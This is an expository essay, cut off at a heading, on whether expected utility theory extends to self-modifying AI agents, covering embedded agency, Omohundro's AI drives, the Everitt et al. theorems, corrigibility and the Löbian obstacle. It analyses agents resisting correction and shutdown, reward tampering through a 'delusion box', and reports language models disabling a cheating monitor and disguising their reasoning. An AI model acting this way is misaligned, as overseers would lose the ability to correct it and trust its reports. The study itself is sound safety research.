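# Do theories of agency built for non-reflective agents extend to self-modifying AI systems?

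## Ordinary theories of agency and what self-modification adds

A theory of rational agency describes how something with goals and incomplete information ought to choose. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists mostly share one, expected utility theory, and apply it to people, firms and machines. It describes an agent that acts on the world but stays the same itself, such as an investor picking a portfolio or a robot picking a direction. Some agents can also examine how they reason and rewrite part of it, or build another agent and hand the work over to it. How much of the ordinary theory still holds for these agents is an open question.

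The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes several existing programs that edit their own code, including one that rewrites its own tools while it works. If engineers rely on a theory that holds only while the agent stays unchanged, their conclusions about one version of a system may not apply to the version it helps to build.

### The standard picture

Expected utility theory deals in acts, states and outcomes. An act is something the agent can do. States, in the definition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, are "things outside the decision-maker's control which influence the outcome". An outcome is what the agent cares about, and it follows from the act and the state together. The agent attaches to each outcome $o$ a number $U(o)$, its utility, and for each act $A$ it has a probability $P_A(o)$ that $o$ will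 come about if it does $A$. The expected utility of the act is the average of the utilities, weighted by those probabilities:

$$EU(A)=\sum_{o}P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

A rational agent picks an act for which this number is highest.

The encyclopedia's example is a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Taking it means a dry but encumbered walk whatever the weather, with utility 5. Leaving it means getting wet if it rains, with utility 0, and a dry, unencumbered walk if it doesn't, with utility 10. Taking it has expected utility 5 and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker takes it. The utilities must reflect how strongly the walker prefers one outcome to another, not just the order of preference. If the three outcomes had utilities 4, 2 and 8, their order would be the same, but leaving the umbrella would have the higher expected utility, 4.4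 compared with 4.

Decision theory doesn't require anyone to justify the 5 or the 10. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains that the theory offers only a minimal account of rationality, which requires beliefs and desires to cohere but leaves aside which desires are appropriate. This limit matters little in the umbrella case. It matters more for an agent that could swap its goals for others, because the theory provides no way to evaluate the swap except by the goals the agent already has.

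Most choices come in series. For these, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, use the framework of general reinforcement learning, the mathematical study of agents that act, observe and collect reward. At each step the agent takes an action $a$ and receives a percept $e$; the pairs so far make up the history $h$. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that assigns an action to every possible history. A belief $\rho$ assigns probabilities to the next percept, given the history and the action. The utility function $u$ scores each history as it unfolds, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later utility count for less. Two linked equations then define what a policy is worth:

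$$Q^{\pi}(ha)=\mathbb{E}_{e\sim\rho}\big[u(hae)+\gamma V^{\pi}(hae)\big],\qquad V^{\pi}(h)=Q^{\pi}\big(h\,\pi(h)\big)$$

$Q$ is the value of doing $a$ now and following $\pi$ afterward, and $V$ is the value of following $\pi$ from now on. An optimal policy has the highest attainable value at every history.

Suppose the walker goes out daily and $\gamma$ is 0.9. Always carrying the umbrella is worth 5 + 4.5 + 4.05 + … = 50, and always leaving it is worth 40. If a perfectly reliable forecast arrives each evening, carrying the umbrella only when the forecast is for rain has an expected utility of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7 a day, or 70 in all. The gain comes entirely from letting the action depend on the history.

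### What the equations take for granted

The belief $\rho$ takes a history and an action as inputs and returns percepts. The world that the agent has beliefs about does not include the machinery that produced the action. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees only the screen and touches only the controller, he can model the whole game in his head, and he never has to think about his own brain. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to improve. She has no controller, and her choice of action is itself a fact about that environment.

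AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a learning agent, is in the same position as Alexei. It weighs every computable environment and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call AIXI a "Cartesian dualist" in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* because nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite its policy, although its actions adapt to what it observes.

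The outside position does real work in the mathematics. Expected utility theory assumes that acts and states are logically independent, so that no state rules out any act. A full description of Emmy's world, however, includes her circuitry, and her circuitry settles what she will do. Offer her a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and suppose she works out from her own design that she will take the ten. The probability that she takes the five is then zero. If she computes the value of taking the five by ordinary conditional probability, she divides by that zero and gets 0/0, as Demski and Garrabrant point out. (For agents that reason by formal proof, a theorem of the logician Martin Löb makes matters worse.)

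Philosophers anticipated this difficulty. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi held that a deliberating agent should assign no probabilities to its own acts, and Leonard Savage's version of the formula doesn't require any. But it does require an outcome for every pairing of act and state, and most of those pairings are contradictions once the state includes Emmy's circuitry. Both remedies exclude the agent's self-knowledge from the problem, which is hard to do when the agent is a program that can read its own source code.

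Calculating an expectation also assumes that the agent knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs, because probability theory gives every logical truth probability 1. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, trace this point to the philosopher Haim Gaifman. They give the example of a bet on the fiftieth digit of pi: a person may be unsure of the digit before calculating it, but an ideal Bayesian reasoner never is. This idealisation is harmless when an agent is deciding whether to take an umbrella. But when an agent is considering whether a rewritten version of its code will reason well, much of its uncertainty is about what a known program will output, and the idealisation rules that uncertainty out.

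The agent also has to be big enough to model its whole environment. Bayesian learning starts with a set of hypotheses, normally including the true one, and eliminates those that the evidence contradicts. Alexei can store every game he might be playing. AIXI can do the equivalent only because it is uncomputable, and so more powerful than any environment it considers. Emmy is smaller than her world, and a complete model of it would have to contain a complete model of her. Economists raise a milder version of this problem for human decision-makers. Hammond (2026), in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, observes that normative models usually assume "a complete and correctly specified decision model". A human planner's model omits whatever the planner failed to think of, but Emmy's would omit part of Emmy no matter how hard she thought.

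The notation contains two more assumptions. First, the utility function $u$ has no time index, so no action can alter it. In the umbrella case, editing the first set of utilities into the second would reverse the walker's behaviour without changing the order of preference. Second, the $\pi$ that governs the future in the first equation is the same $\pi$ the agent is evaluating now, so the agent's later choices follow its present rule.

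That last assumption fails in a classic case from decision theory. Ulysses wants to sail past the sirens unbound and continue home, but he foresees that their song would change his preferences and that he would stay on their island for good. A naive Ulysses plans as though his later self will obey him. A sophisticated one treats his future preferences as a state of the world, assigns probability 1 to staying if unbound, and has the crew tie him to the mast. The standard formula handles this easily. But Ulysses restricts only his later options. He cannot remove his susceptibility to the song, whereas an agent that can edit itself might be able to.

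### Reflection comes in degrees

An agent is non-reflective if the theory describing it gives it no model of its own reasoning and no action that changes its goals, beliefs or decision procedure. A reflective agent can reason about its own reasoning and evaluate or change its own make-up. Reflection is only one part of being embedded. Demski and Garrabrant list four marks of an embedded agent: it can reason about and improve itself, it lacks well-defined input and output channels, it is smaller than its environment, and it consists of parts similar to the rest of the world. They warn that the four are entangled, since an agent can improve itself only because it has parts to work on.

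Computer scientists defined reflection well before this literature. In 1987 Maes, in *Concepts and Experiments in Computational Reflection*, described a reflective system as one that is "about itself in a causally connected way". She illustrates causal connection with a program that steers a robot arm and stores the arm's position. Pushing the arm changes the stored position, and changing the stored position moves the arm. In a reflective system, the stored structures represent the system's own computation, and changing them changes that computation.

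Self-modification is an action by which an agent changes its own future policy, goals or code. Everitt and colleagues represent such an action as a pair consisting of what the agent does in the world and the policy it will use at the next step. In a second version of their model, the pair contains the agent's next utility function instead of its next policy. Their definition includes a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer. The dissertation *Reflective Reasoning* requires a reflective system to make "controlled and deliberated changes to itself", so the rover's self-modification is not reflective.

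Maes counts learning systems as examples of self-modification, but Everitt and colleagues do not. An ordinary learning algorithm changes its behavior as it gains experience, but a single policy describes all of that behavior, because a policy assigns an action to every history. The narrower usage, which excludes ordinary learning, is better here. Seen from outside, a program that rewrites itself also amounts to a single policy, but unlike an ordinary learner, it can weigh which policy to follow.

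A successor is the later agent whose decisions the present agent has to evaluate in advance. It may be a modified version of the present agent or a new machine. Demski and Garrabrant see no deep difference between the two, since an embedded agent's future self is just another part of its environment.

Few real systems are clearly on one side of the line. A thermostat represents the temperature of a room but nothing about thermostats, and its set point changes only when a person turns the dial. A bacterium is a less clear case because it builds copies of itself, but it doesn't evaluate them. Natural selection sorts them afterwards, so its daughter cells are not successors in the sense just given.

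A chess program may do slightly more. Maes counts "computation about which computation to pursue next" among the everyday forms of reflection, and a program does some of this when it decides how much of its clock to spend on a position. But none of its moves can alter its goal. Everitt and colleagues imagine a chess-playing agent with a buggy text interface, where typing a certain string instead of a move resets the agent's utility function to a constant 1. The bug lets the agent modify itself without any change in how well it plays.

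The Darwin Gödel Machine goes much further. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with a single coding agent that edits its own code. They tested each new version on programming tasks and kept the working versions as parents for later ones. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial. The language model inside the Darwin Gödel Machine's agent does not change, and the agent cannot access the procedure that selects which versions to develop. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), two other systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, allow the modification procedure itself to be edited. It is therefore useful to ask how much of itself any given system represents and how much of that it can change.

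### What it would mean for the old theory to extend

The simplest possibility is that expected utility theory applies to reflective agents unchanged. Like sophisticated Ulysses, the agent counts facts about its later self among the states and changes to itself among the acts, then calculates expected utility as before. This works as long as the agent can predict its later self well enough to fill in the decision table. Ulysses only had to predict that he would give in to the Sirens. An agent designing a successor more capable than itself would have to predict far more, including decisions it could not have worked out alone, since getting those decisions is the point of building the successor.

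A theory can also survive as a special case of a wider one, as physicists expect of an older theory when a new one replaces it. The model of Everitt and colleagues has this property by construction. Giving the agent only one policy to choose from, they write, "brings back a standard agent". This property is easy to achieve, since any theory in which self-modification can be turned off will reduce to the old theory when it is off.

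Decision theory offers a less trivial example. Evidential decision theory evaluates an act by the outcomes an agent should expect on learning that it has done it, and causal decision theory by what the act causes. If the act and the state of the world together determine the outcome, the two theories agree whenever the acts are probabilistically independent of the states. They can disagree when an agent's choice is evidence about the rest of the world. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, build agents that predict their own actions along with everything else and reason evidentially. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Classical game theory recommends defecting, even against an identical copy. When two identical copies of a self-predicting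 agent play, each expects the other to choose as it does, so both cooperate. A wider theory can therefore agree with the old one wherever choices carry no evidence about the rest of the world, and still recommend the opposite where they do.

The remaining answer, that the ordinary theories must be replaced, is closest to Demski and Garrabrant's view. Standard optimisation takes a function from actions to rewards and returns the best action, but an embedded agent has no such function. Demski and Garrabrant think embedded agents face several problems "different in kind" from AIXI's, so approximate solutions to AIXI's problem would not be enough. Their informal survey shows that the usual formalisms fail, but it does not rule out a broader formalism that contains them. They also accept that AIXI is informative about any part of a realistic agent's thinking that approximates Bayesian updating.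 That leaves room for a mixed answer, in which the theory of valuing outcomes carries over mostly intact but the theory of belief needs rebuilding.

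## Self-modification treated as one more action

The most conservative way to extend expected utility theory is to keep the formula unchanged and add self-modification to the list of possible acts. An agent then weighs an edit to its code the same way the walker weighs taking an umbrella.

### Why an agent would protect its goals

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro used this way of thinking to argue that almost all self-improving AI systems would protect their utility functions from modification. He called this a drive, meaning a tendency that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

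A change to a system's software affects everything the system does afterwards. A faster algorithm helps with every later task that uses it, so a system with almost any goal has a reason to improve itself. A change of goal also has lasting effects, but they are harmful by the standard of the present goal. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, imagines a book-loving agent that starts burning books at a malicious arsonist's suggestion. When the arsonist makes the suggestion, the agent can judge it only by its love of books, which makes accepting a terrible move.

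Omohundro also thinks that self-modification makes expected utility theory more accurate. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste fuel. Competitors and natural selection put pressure only on flaws that somebody is exploiting now, whereas a system that inspects its own design can look for the rest. If that is right, self-modifying agents will come to fit the ordinary theory even if they don't at first. But the traveller has to drop one of the three preferences, and Omohundro's argument doesn't establish which one.

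Jürgen Schmidhuber had already built goal protection into the Gödel machine. The design that Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes runs an ordinary problem-solving program alongside a program that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its initial code, its environment and its utility function $u$. The statement it must prove before a rewrite has this form:

$$u(\text{switch to the new code now})>u(\text{keep the present code})$$

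Both sides of the test use the current utility function. Keeping the present code means continuing to search, so the right-hand side already includes the value of any better rewrite the machine might find later. Schmidhuber concludes that, if the axioms are consistent, making a rewrite that passes the test is better than waiting for another one. The machine may replace its utility function only if the new one is provably better according to the old one.

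A Gödel machine can discard any part of itself except its goal. For example, if its environment gives the most reward for repeating one simple action forever, as fast as possible, the machine may delete its own proof searcher because running it wastes time.

### Three ways to score a change of goal

Everitt and colleagues turned Omohundro's argument into theorems, and found that it holds for only one of three ways an agent might compute value. Their paired actions take the form $a=(\check a,\pi')$, with the world action first and the next policy second. If the agent changes its utility function to $u'$ instead, $\pi'$ is a policy that is optimal for $u'$. (Strictly, the agent picks a name for a policy, such as a computer program. There are always more policies than actions, so some policies have no name, but one can always add a name for an optimal policy.)

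Once goals can change, the formula has to specify which utility function scores the future and which policy acts in it. Write $u$ and $\pi$ for the agent's current utility function and policy, and $u'$ and $\pi'$ for the ones its action installs. The three value functions are:

$$Q_{\text{hedonistic}}^{\pi}(ha)=\mathbb{E}\big[u'(hae)+\gamma V_{\text{hedonistic}}^{\pi}(hae)\big]$$

$$Q_{\text{ignorant}}^{\pi}(ha)=\mathbb{E}\big[u(hae)+\gamma V_{\text{ignorant}}^{\pi}(hae)\big]$$

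$$Q_{\text{realistic}}(ha)=\mathbb{E}\big[u(hae)+\gamma V_{\text{realistic}}^{\pi'}(hae)\big]$$

A hedonistic agent scores each step with the utility function it will have just after that step. An ignorant agent scores every step with its current utility function but assumes that its current policy will keep choosing its actions, even if it has just installed another. A realistic agent also scores every step with its current utility function, but correctly expects the installed policy to take over.

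Everitt and colleagues argue that designers who forget about self-modification are likely to build an agent that uses the ignorant or the hedonistic formula, though nobody would choose either on purpose. The ignorant formula is the standard one applied to a world in which actions can affect the agent. The hedonistic formula is a risk for agents that optimise their utility of the moment at every step, as in reinforcement learning.

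The chess-playing agent can use its text interface to replace its utility function with a constant 1. Suppose careful play earns an expected 0.6 per step under the original function and careless play earns 0.1, with a discount factor of $\gamma=0.9$. Under that function, careful play forever is worth 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6, and careless play forever is worth 1. Suppose also that an agent with the constant function plays carelessly, because every move gives it utility 1. The agent is deciding whether to make the swap in the same step as one more careful move.

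The hedonistic agent scores the swap with the new function, which gives 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Keeping the old function is worth 6, so the agent swaps. The ignorant agent expects careful play to continue after the swap, so the swap is worth 0.6 + 0.9 × 6 = 6, the same as keeping the old function. The realistic agent expects careless play after the swap, which its current function values at only 1, so the swap is worth 0.6 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5.

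| Agent | Future scored by | Later moves chosen by | Keep | Swap | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | New function | Current policy | 6 | 10 | Swaps |
| Ignorant | Current function | Current policy | 6 | 6 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | Current function | Installed policy | 6 | 1.5 | Refuses |

### What the theorems prove

According to Theorem 14, a policy that always installs the constant function has the highest possible hedonistic value at every history, whatever else it does in the world. That value is $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is the maximum because no utility function in the model exceeds 1. Even the last action before the swap can be arbitrary, since the new function scores that action too. Everitt and colleagues note that an equivalent theorem holds for a hedonistic agent that correctly predicts its later policy, so foresight doesn't change the result. In the worst case,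 a hedonistic agent pursues only its own survival so that it can keep receiving its score.

Theorem 15 generalises the tie by showing that two policies have equal ignorant values if they differ only in the modification they make at some point. Like the rover that damages its computer on a rock, an ignorant agent has no reason either to modify itself or to avoid doing so.

Theorem 16 is reassuring. If the agent's first policy is optimal by the realistic value function, then at every later step the agent's next action is as good by the original utility function as the one it would have taken under its first policy. This holds whatever the agent has observed and whatever policies it has installed.

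The proof is by induction. Suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and is considering a new policy that would act suboptimally after some percept $e^*$. Installing its first policy instead would be worth at least as much after every other percept and strictly more after $e^*$. In this model, the agent must assign every percept a positive probability, so the first policy has a strictly higher expected value, and an optimal agent won't install the new one. The same reasoning then applies at the next step.

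Theorem 16 covers only the histories that the agent's own choices lead to, so a successor may contain very bad instructions for situations that its predecessors' choices rule out.

The theorem also allows plenty of self-modification. An agent can speed up its code if the faster version chooses equally well, and it can even replace its utility function. If the chess agent with the constant function happened to break its ties in favour of careful play, the swap would be worth 6 and the realistic agent would have no reason to reject it. The agent's behaviour therefore continues to serve the old goal, but the stored goal may change. An earlier result by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard established only that some optimal policy does not modify itself. Everitt and colleagues point out that this is also true of ignorant agents, so the result offers little protection.

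Expected utility theory extends easily to self-modification in this model because self-modification only gives the agent new ways to produce behaviour that was already available to it. Everitt and colleagues prove that for every self-modifying policy there is a policy that never self-modifies, gives the same probabilities to events in the world and has the same value. For example, "play one careful move, swap, then play carelessly" is worth 1.5, and so is "play one careful move, then play carelessly". They also call the good performance of realistic agents "nearly tautological", since realistic value is expected performance by the first utility function. The more useful finding is that the safe formula differs only slightly from the two unsafe ones.

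### What the model assumes

That equivalence assumes modification independence, meaning that neither the agent's utility nor its beliefs about the next percept depend on which modifications it has made. A modification therefore matters only through its effect on the agent's later behaviour.

Omohundro lists three cases in which a system would want to change its utility function, and all of them break this assumption. In one, the system's utility is the total time that its stored utility function equals zero. In another, the utility function takes up so much storage that deleting the unused parts is worthwhile. He finds both unlikely. The third, which he credits to Carl Shulman, is deterrence, and it's harder to dismiss.

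Suppose a thief would gain 5 units of utility by stealing something worth 10 to the agent, and retaliation would reduce the agent's utility by 3 and the thief's by 8. After a theft, retaliating would increase the agent's loss from 10 to 13, so the agent wouldn't do it. The thief can predict this, so it steals. But if the agent changes its utility function to value retribution and lets the thief inspect the result, the thief expects to lose 3 overall and doesn't steal. The change leaves the agent better off by its original goals. Theorem 16 doesn't apply, because the thief's behaviour reaches the agent as a percept and depends on the agent's code. Such cases would be common in a world where agents can read one another's source code.

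The agent must also know what each modification would do. The chess agent could reject the swap only because it foresaw careless play. Everitt and colleagues call relaxing this assumption an important next step, since a real system would have to learn the effects of editing itself. Agents that optimise only approximately raise further problems. However, the model lets the agent make any modification at any time, and an agent with fewer opportunities to modify itself has fewer ways to go wrong.

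In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author give a different reason to deny that instrumental rationality requires agents to preserve their goals. They argue that abandoning a goal makes an agent worse at achieving it, but by then the agent no longer has that goal, so it hasn't neglected the means to anything it wants.

This does not refute Theorem 16. The realistic chess agent compares 1.5 with 6 while it still has the old goal, and takes the 6. But the theorem applies only to agents that judge the future by their current goals. It doesn't prove that every rational agent must do so, and Omohundro's claim about almost all advanced systems needs that further premise.

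### When the world can reach the agent's inputs and code

An agent can keep its utility function intact and still feed it false information. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't rule out the chess agent tampering with the chess program so that it reports wins. Five years earlier, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau studied this possibility by asking what four variants of AIXI would do with a "delusion box", which lets an agent rewrite its observations before they arrive.

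The reinforcement learner sets its reward to 1 permanently. Let $P$ be the probability it gives to the box being real and $\bar r$ the reward it expects without using the box. Its expected reward per step is more than $P$ if it uses the box and less than $P\bar r+(1-P)$ if it doesn't, even if it would expect full reward in a world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box whenever $P>1/(2-\bar r)$, and may use it at lower probabilities. If the expected reward is 0.6, as for the chess agent, this threshold is about 71 per cent.

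An agent that seeks correct predictions uses the box to give itself a predictable sequence of observations. An agent with a fixed goal also uses the box whenever faking the observations that satisfy the goal is quicker than getting them from the environment. Only an agent that seeks knowledge avoids relying on the box, because it learns little from inputs it made up.

Omohundro's remedy for this kind of cheating is to define utility by what happens in the world instead of by an internal register. This is hard to do. The goal-seeking agent's utility function contains no reward register, but because the function takes only observations as input, the box can still fool the agent. Ring and Orseau remark that the Gödel machine is no safer.

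Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and overwrite the agent's code. They compare the reinforcement learner with a "survival agent", which gets utility 1 when its original code is intact and 0 otherwise. In the special case they analyze, the learner's code can only be the original or a simpleton program that always sets the reward to 0. An optimal learner with a delusion box gets full reward exactly when its code is intact, so it behaves like the survival agent. This outcome is close to the worst case for hedonistic agents, but the learner reaches it without changing its utility function. Ring and Orseau expect the result to hold more widely, but their argument covers only two programs and an agent that already knows its environment.

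A year later, Orseau and Ring removed the boundary between agent and world. In their framework, presented in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), the environment performs all the agent's computations. Fallenstein and Soares (2014) explain in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* that the optimal policy here is the best initial program that fits on the machine, judged by the total discounted reward that follows from running it. AIXI's definition assumes that its future versions will maximise expected utility. Orseau and Ring's definition does not, because the environment determines what the first program turns into. Their definition still uses expected utility to choose that first program, but it drops the recursion in which today's value includes the value of choosing well tomorrow.

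### The cost: resistance to correction

An agent that refuses to change its own goal has the same reason to stop anyone else from changing it. Omohundro's chess robot resists being unplugged because it can't play chess when it is off. Everitt and colleagues list resistance to correction first among the drawbacks of realistic agents. An agent given the wrong utility function will try to keep it. An agent whose utility function is meant to improve as it learns will want to modify itself to stop learning.

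In the chess example, suppose the designers will replace the agent's goal after the next move, and its play under the new goal will earn 0.1 per step as measured by the old goal. By that measure, the agent expects a total of 1.5 if it accepts the correction and 6 if it escapes it. To block the correction, the realistic agent would give up any amount less than 4.5, which is three quarters of the value it expects if it escapes.

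Researchers call a goal corrigible if it gives an agent no incentive to resist such corrections. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) offers a method for turning nearly any goal into a corrigible one. Formally, Hudson defines a goal as corrigible if the agent's set of best actions is the same whether updates sent through designated channels take effect or leave the agent's goal unchanged.

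The recipe begins by letting the agent refuse any update at no cost, which looks like a step backwards. Each action now has two versions, $a_0$, which refuses updates, and $a_1$, which accepts them. Since refusal is free, the agent has no reason to pay for any other way of blocking updates. Hudson then replaces the agent's goal with a reward for the current action alone:

$$R_C(s,a_i)=Q_G(s,a_0)+\delta\cdot[\,i=1\,]$$

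Here $s$ is the current state, $Q_G(s,a_0)$ is the long-run value, under the original goal $G$, of taking the action while refusing updates, and $\delta$ is a small bonus for actions that accept them. An agent that accepts updates therefore receives the value it would have received by refusing, plus $\delta$.

Suppose the chess agent could disconnect the designers' channel at a loss of 0.2. Under the original goal, playing and refusing is worth 6, disconnecting is worth 5.8, and playing and accepting is worth 1.5. With a bonus of 0.1, the new rewards are 6.1 for playing and accepting, 6 for playing and refusing, and at most 5.9 for disconnecting, so the agent plays chess and lets the designers correct it. It still rejects the swap to the constant function, because Hudson's $Q_G$, like the realistic value function, is calculated on the assumption that an agent with a new goal will pursue it.

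Hudson proves that the recipe produces a corrigible goal whenever the original goal doesn't value its own preservation for its own sake. The new goal also performs as well as the original up to the first update request, if an action has the same effects whichever goal motivates it. The deterrence case would violate this condition too.

A theoretical drawback is that the transformed agent has a discount factor of zero, so it no longer cares about its future at all. It takes the long run into account only through a prediction about a future in which it refuses updates, so it may start a long job that a correction will leave half finished. Hudson also considers goals for which the chance of being interrupted partway through an action never changes which action is best. When the set of actions is rich enough, every such goal must reward actions independently of their actual results, whereas in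 the standard picture an act is only as good as its outcomes.

Corrigibility is of little use if the agent can build an incorrigible replacement. Hudson calls a goal recursively corrigible if it is corrigible and any agents it gives an incentive to create also have recursively corrigible goals. The extended recipe lets an agent refuse updates to its successors too, and subtracts a large penalty from any action that creates a successor whose goal is not recursively corrigible. The proof assumes a known list of such actions, so it takes the hard part of the successor problem as given. Hudson leaves open how to draw up the list, but suggests that in the short term it could contain actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal.

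The experiments are small. In a grid world where a shutdown signal arrived 90 per cent of the time, agents trained on the transformed goal accepted shutdown in 89 per cent of 64 runs, and none of four other training methods reached 10 per cent. Hudson also gave three language models programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating, under a monitor that would stop them if their reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. When the models could switch the monitor off, they did so 73 per cent of the time under the original goal and 1 per cent under the transformed one. But the prompt for the transformed goal included an instruction to act as though they would disable the monitor "without actually disabling the monitor", so this drop mainly shows that they followed instructions. The fall in attempts to disguise their reasoning, from 17 per cent to almost none, is better evidence, because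 the prompt included that instruction only indirectly. The models cheated about as often under both goals.

Some gaps remain even if the training works perfectly. If the agent can block updates by some other route without any loss, the transformed goal gives it no reason to refrain, so Hudson advises designers to ensure that blocking them causes the agent at least a small loss. An agent may also cut off the channel as a side effect of something else, or do serious harm before anyone asks it to stop. Because a corrigible agent accepts whatever comes through the designated channel, whoever controls that channel can give it worse goals as easily as better ones.

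## Why a proof-based agent cannot trust an equally strong successor

The realistic chess agent turns down a new goal because it knows how the accompanying policy would play. An agent that builds a successor to solve problems too hard for itself doesn't know how the successor will act. The programmers of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, couldn't work out its moves in advance either. But they knew how it searched through possible games, and as Arbital's *Vingean reflection* explains, this gave them good reason to believe that it would try to win.

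The Vingean principle, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, holds that an agent must be able to trust a successor without predicting its particular actions. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, made this a requirement for theories of self-improving agents. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), an agent that could predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. Expected utility maximisation doesn't meet the requirement, because the textbook method works backwards from the last choice, settling every later decision before the first one.

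Formal proof looks more promising, because a programmer who doesn't know everything a program will do can still prove that it never deletes a certain file. MIRI thought real agents were unlikely to base all their behaviour on proofs, but considered proof the best available model of abstract reasoning.

### Two registers and a missing step

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff modelled an agent that takes an action only if it can prove that the action will either achieve its goal or change nothing that matters. They asked whether such an agent would approve building another like it. If it does, and every successor does the same, the design repeats like tiles on a floor. A property tiles if an agent that has it sees no reason to remove it from its later selves or successors.

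Suppose, for illustration, that two memory registers have to hold numbers whose sum is 8 and whose product is 12. Writing such a pair earns 20 dollars, leaving the registers alone earns nothing, and writing any other pair costs 1,000 dollars. The agent could find 2 and 6 by itself, check the arithmetic and write them down. It could also build a successor to look for the pair. After reading the successor's code, it would want to reason like this:

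1. The successor writes a pair only after finding a proof that the pair meets both conditions.
2. If it finds no proof, it writes nothing and the payoff is 0.
3. So if it writes a pair, there is a proof that the pair meets both conditions.
4. So if it writes a pair, the pair meets both conditions.
5. So building the successor leads to a payoff of 20 or 0, and never to a loss of 1,000.

The code itself establishes everything down to line 3. Line 4 needs something more, because it moves from the existence of a proof to the truth of what it proves. Let $T$ be the agent's axioms and rules of inference, $T'$ the successor's, and $\Box_{T'}\varphi$ the statement that $T'$ proves $\varphi$. The agent needs the soundness schema:

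$$T\vdash\Box_{T'}\varphi(x)\rightarrow\varphi(x)\qquad\text{for every formula }\varphi$$

The symbol $\vdash$ means "proves". In the example, $\varphi(x)$ is the statement that the pair $x$ meets both conditions.

The agent would not need the schema if it ran the successor's search in advance and saw that it would choose 2 and 6. But then the agent would have done the successor's work, which the Vingean principle rules out. In this model, the agent may make claims about every pair the successor could write, but not about the particular pair it will write.

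Even when $T$ and $T'$ are the same theory, the schema requires more of the agent than it already does. The agent acts on each proof it finds in $T$, but the schema requires it to prove that all proofs in $T$ are right, including those its successor finds.

### Löb's theorem

In 1955 Martin Löb proved that if a theory $T$ containing basic arithmetic proves $\Box\varphi\rightarrow\varphi$, where $\Box$ now means "$T$ proves", then $T$ already proves $\varphi$. A theory can therefore prove that its own proofs of a statement are reliable only if it can already prove that statement.

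Suppose the agent's theory contained the soundness schema for itself, and let $\varphi$ be the statement that 3 and 5 meet both conditions. By Löb's theorem, the theory would prove $\varphi$, and therefore that 3 × 5 = 12. It also proves that 3 × 5 = 15, so it would be inconsistent and would prove every statement, including that writing 3 and 5 was a good idea. The agent could find that proof, write 3 and 5, and lose 1,000 dollars.

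The proof of Löb's theorem uses three facts about $T$:

- If $T$ proves a statement, it also proves that the statement is provable, because checking a proof is a mechanical calculation.
- $T$ proves that if an implication and its premise are both provable, so is its conclusion.
- $T$ proves that if a statement is provable, then it is provable that it is provable.

It also uses Kurt Gödel's technique for constructing sentences that refer to themselves. Here the technique gives a sentence $L$ that is equivalent in $T$ to $\Box L\rightarrow\varphi$, or "if $T$ proves this sentence, then $\varphi$". Now assume that $T$ proves $\Box\varphi\rightarrow\varphi$.

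1. By the definition of $L$, $T$ proves $L\rightarrow(\Box L\rightarrow\varphi)$.
2. $T$ also proves that this implication is provable, and so it proves $\Box L\rightarrow(\Box\Box L\rightarrow\Box\varphi)$.
3. Since $T$ proves $\Box L\rightarrow\Box\Box L$, it proves $\Box L\rightarrow\Box\varphi$.
4. Together with the assumption, this gives $\Box L\rightarrow\varphi$.
5. That statement is equivalent to $L$, so $T$ proves $L$.
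6. Because $T$ proves $L$, it also proves $\Box L$.
7. From lines 4 and 6, $T$ proves $\varphi$.

If $\varphi$ is the statement that 0 = 1, then $\Box\varphi\rightarrow\varphi$ is equivalent to the claim that $T$ is consistent. Löb's theorem therefore implies Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that no consistent theory of this kind proves its own consistency.

A consistent proof system cannot prove that everything it proves is true, so a proof-based agent cannot certify an equally strong successor. This is called the Löbian obstacle. It applies even if the successor is an exact copy, so the agent can't certify itself either. The obstacle remains when computing power is limited, because a version of Löb's theorem holds for provers with limited memory and speed.

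Relaxing the agent's standard of proof can make things worse. Suppose the agent counts an action as acceptable if the action is safe or if the agent can prove that it is acceptable. By this definition, any action that is provably acceptable is acceptable. By Löb's theorem, the agent can then prove that every action is acceptable, including writing 3 and 5.

### Trust that runs out

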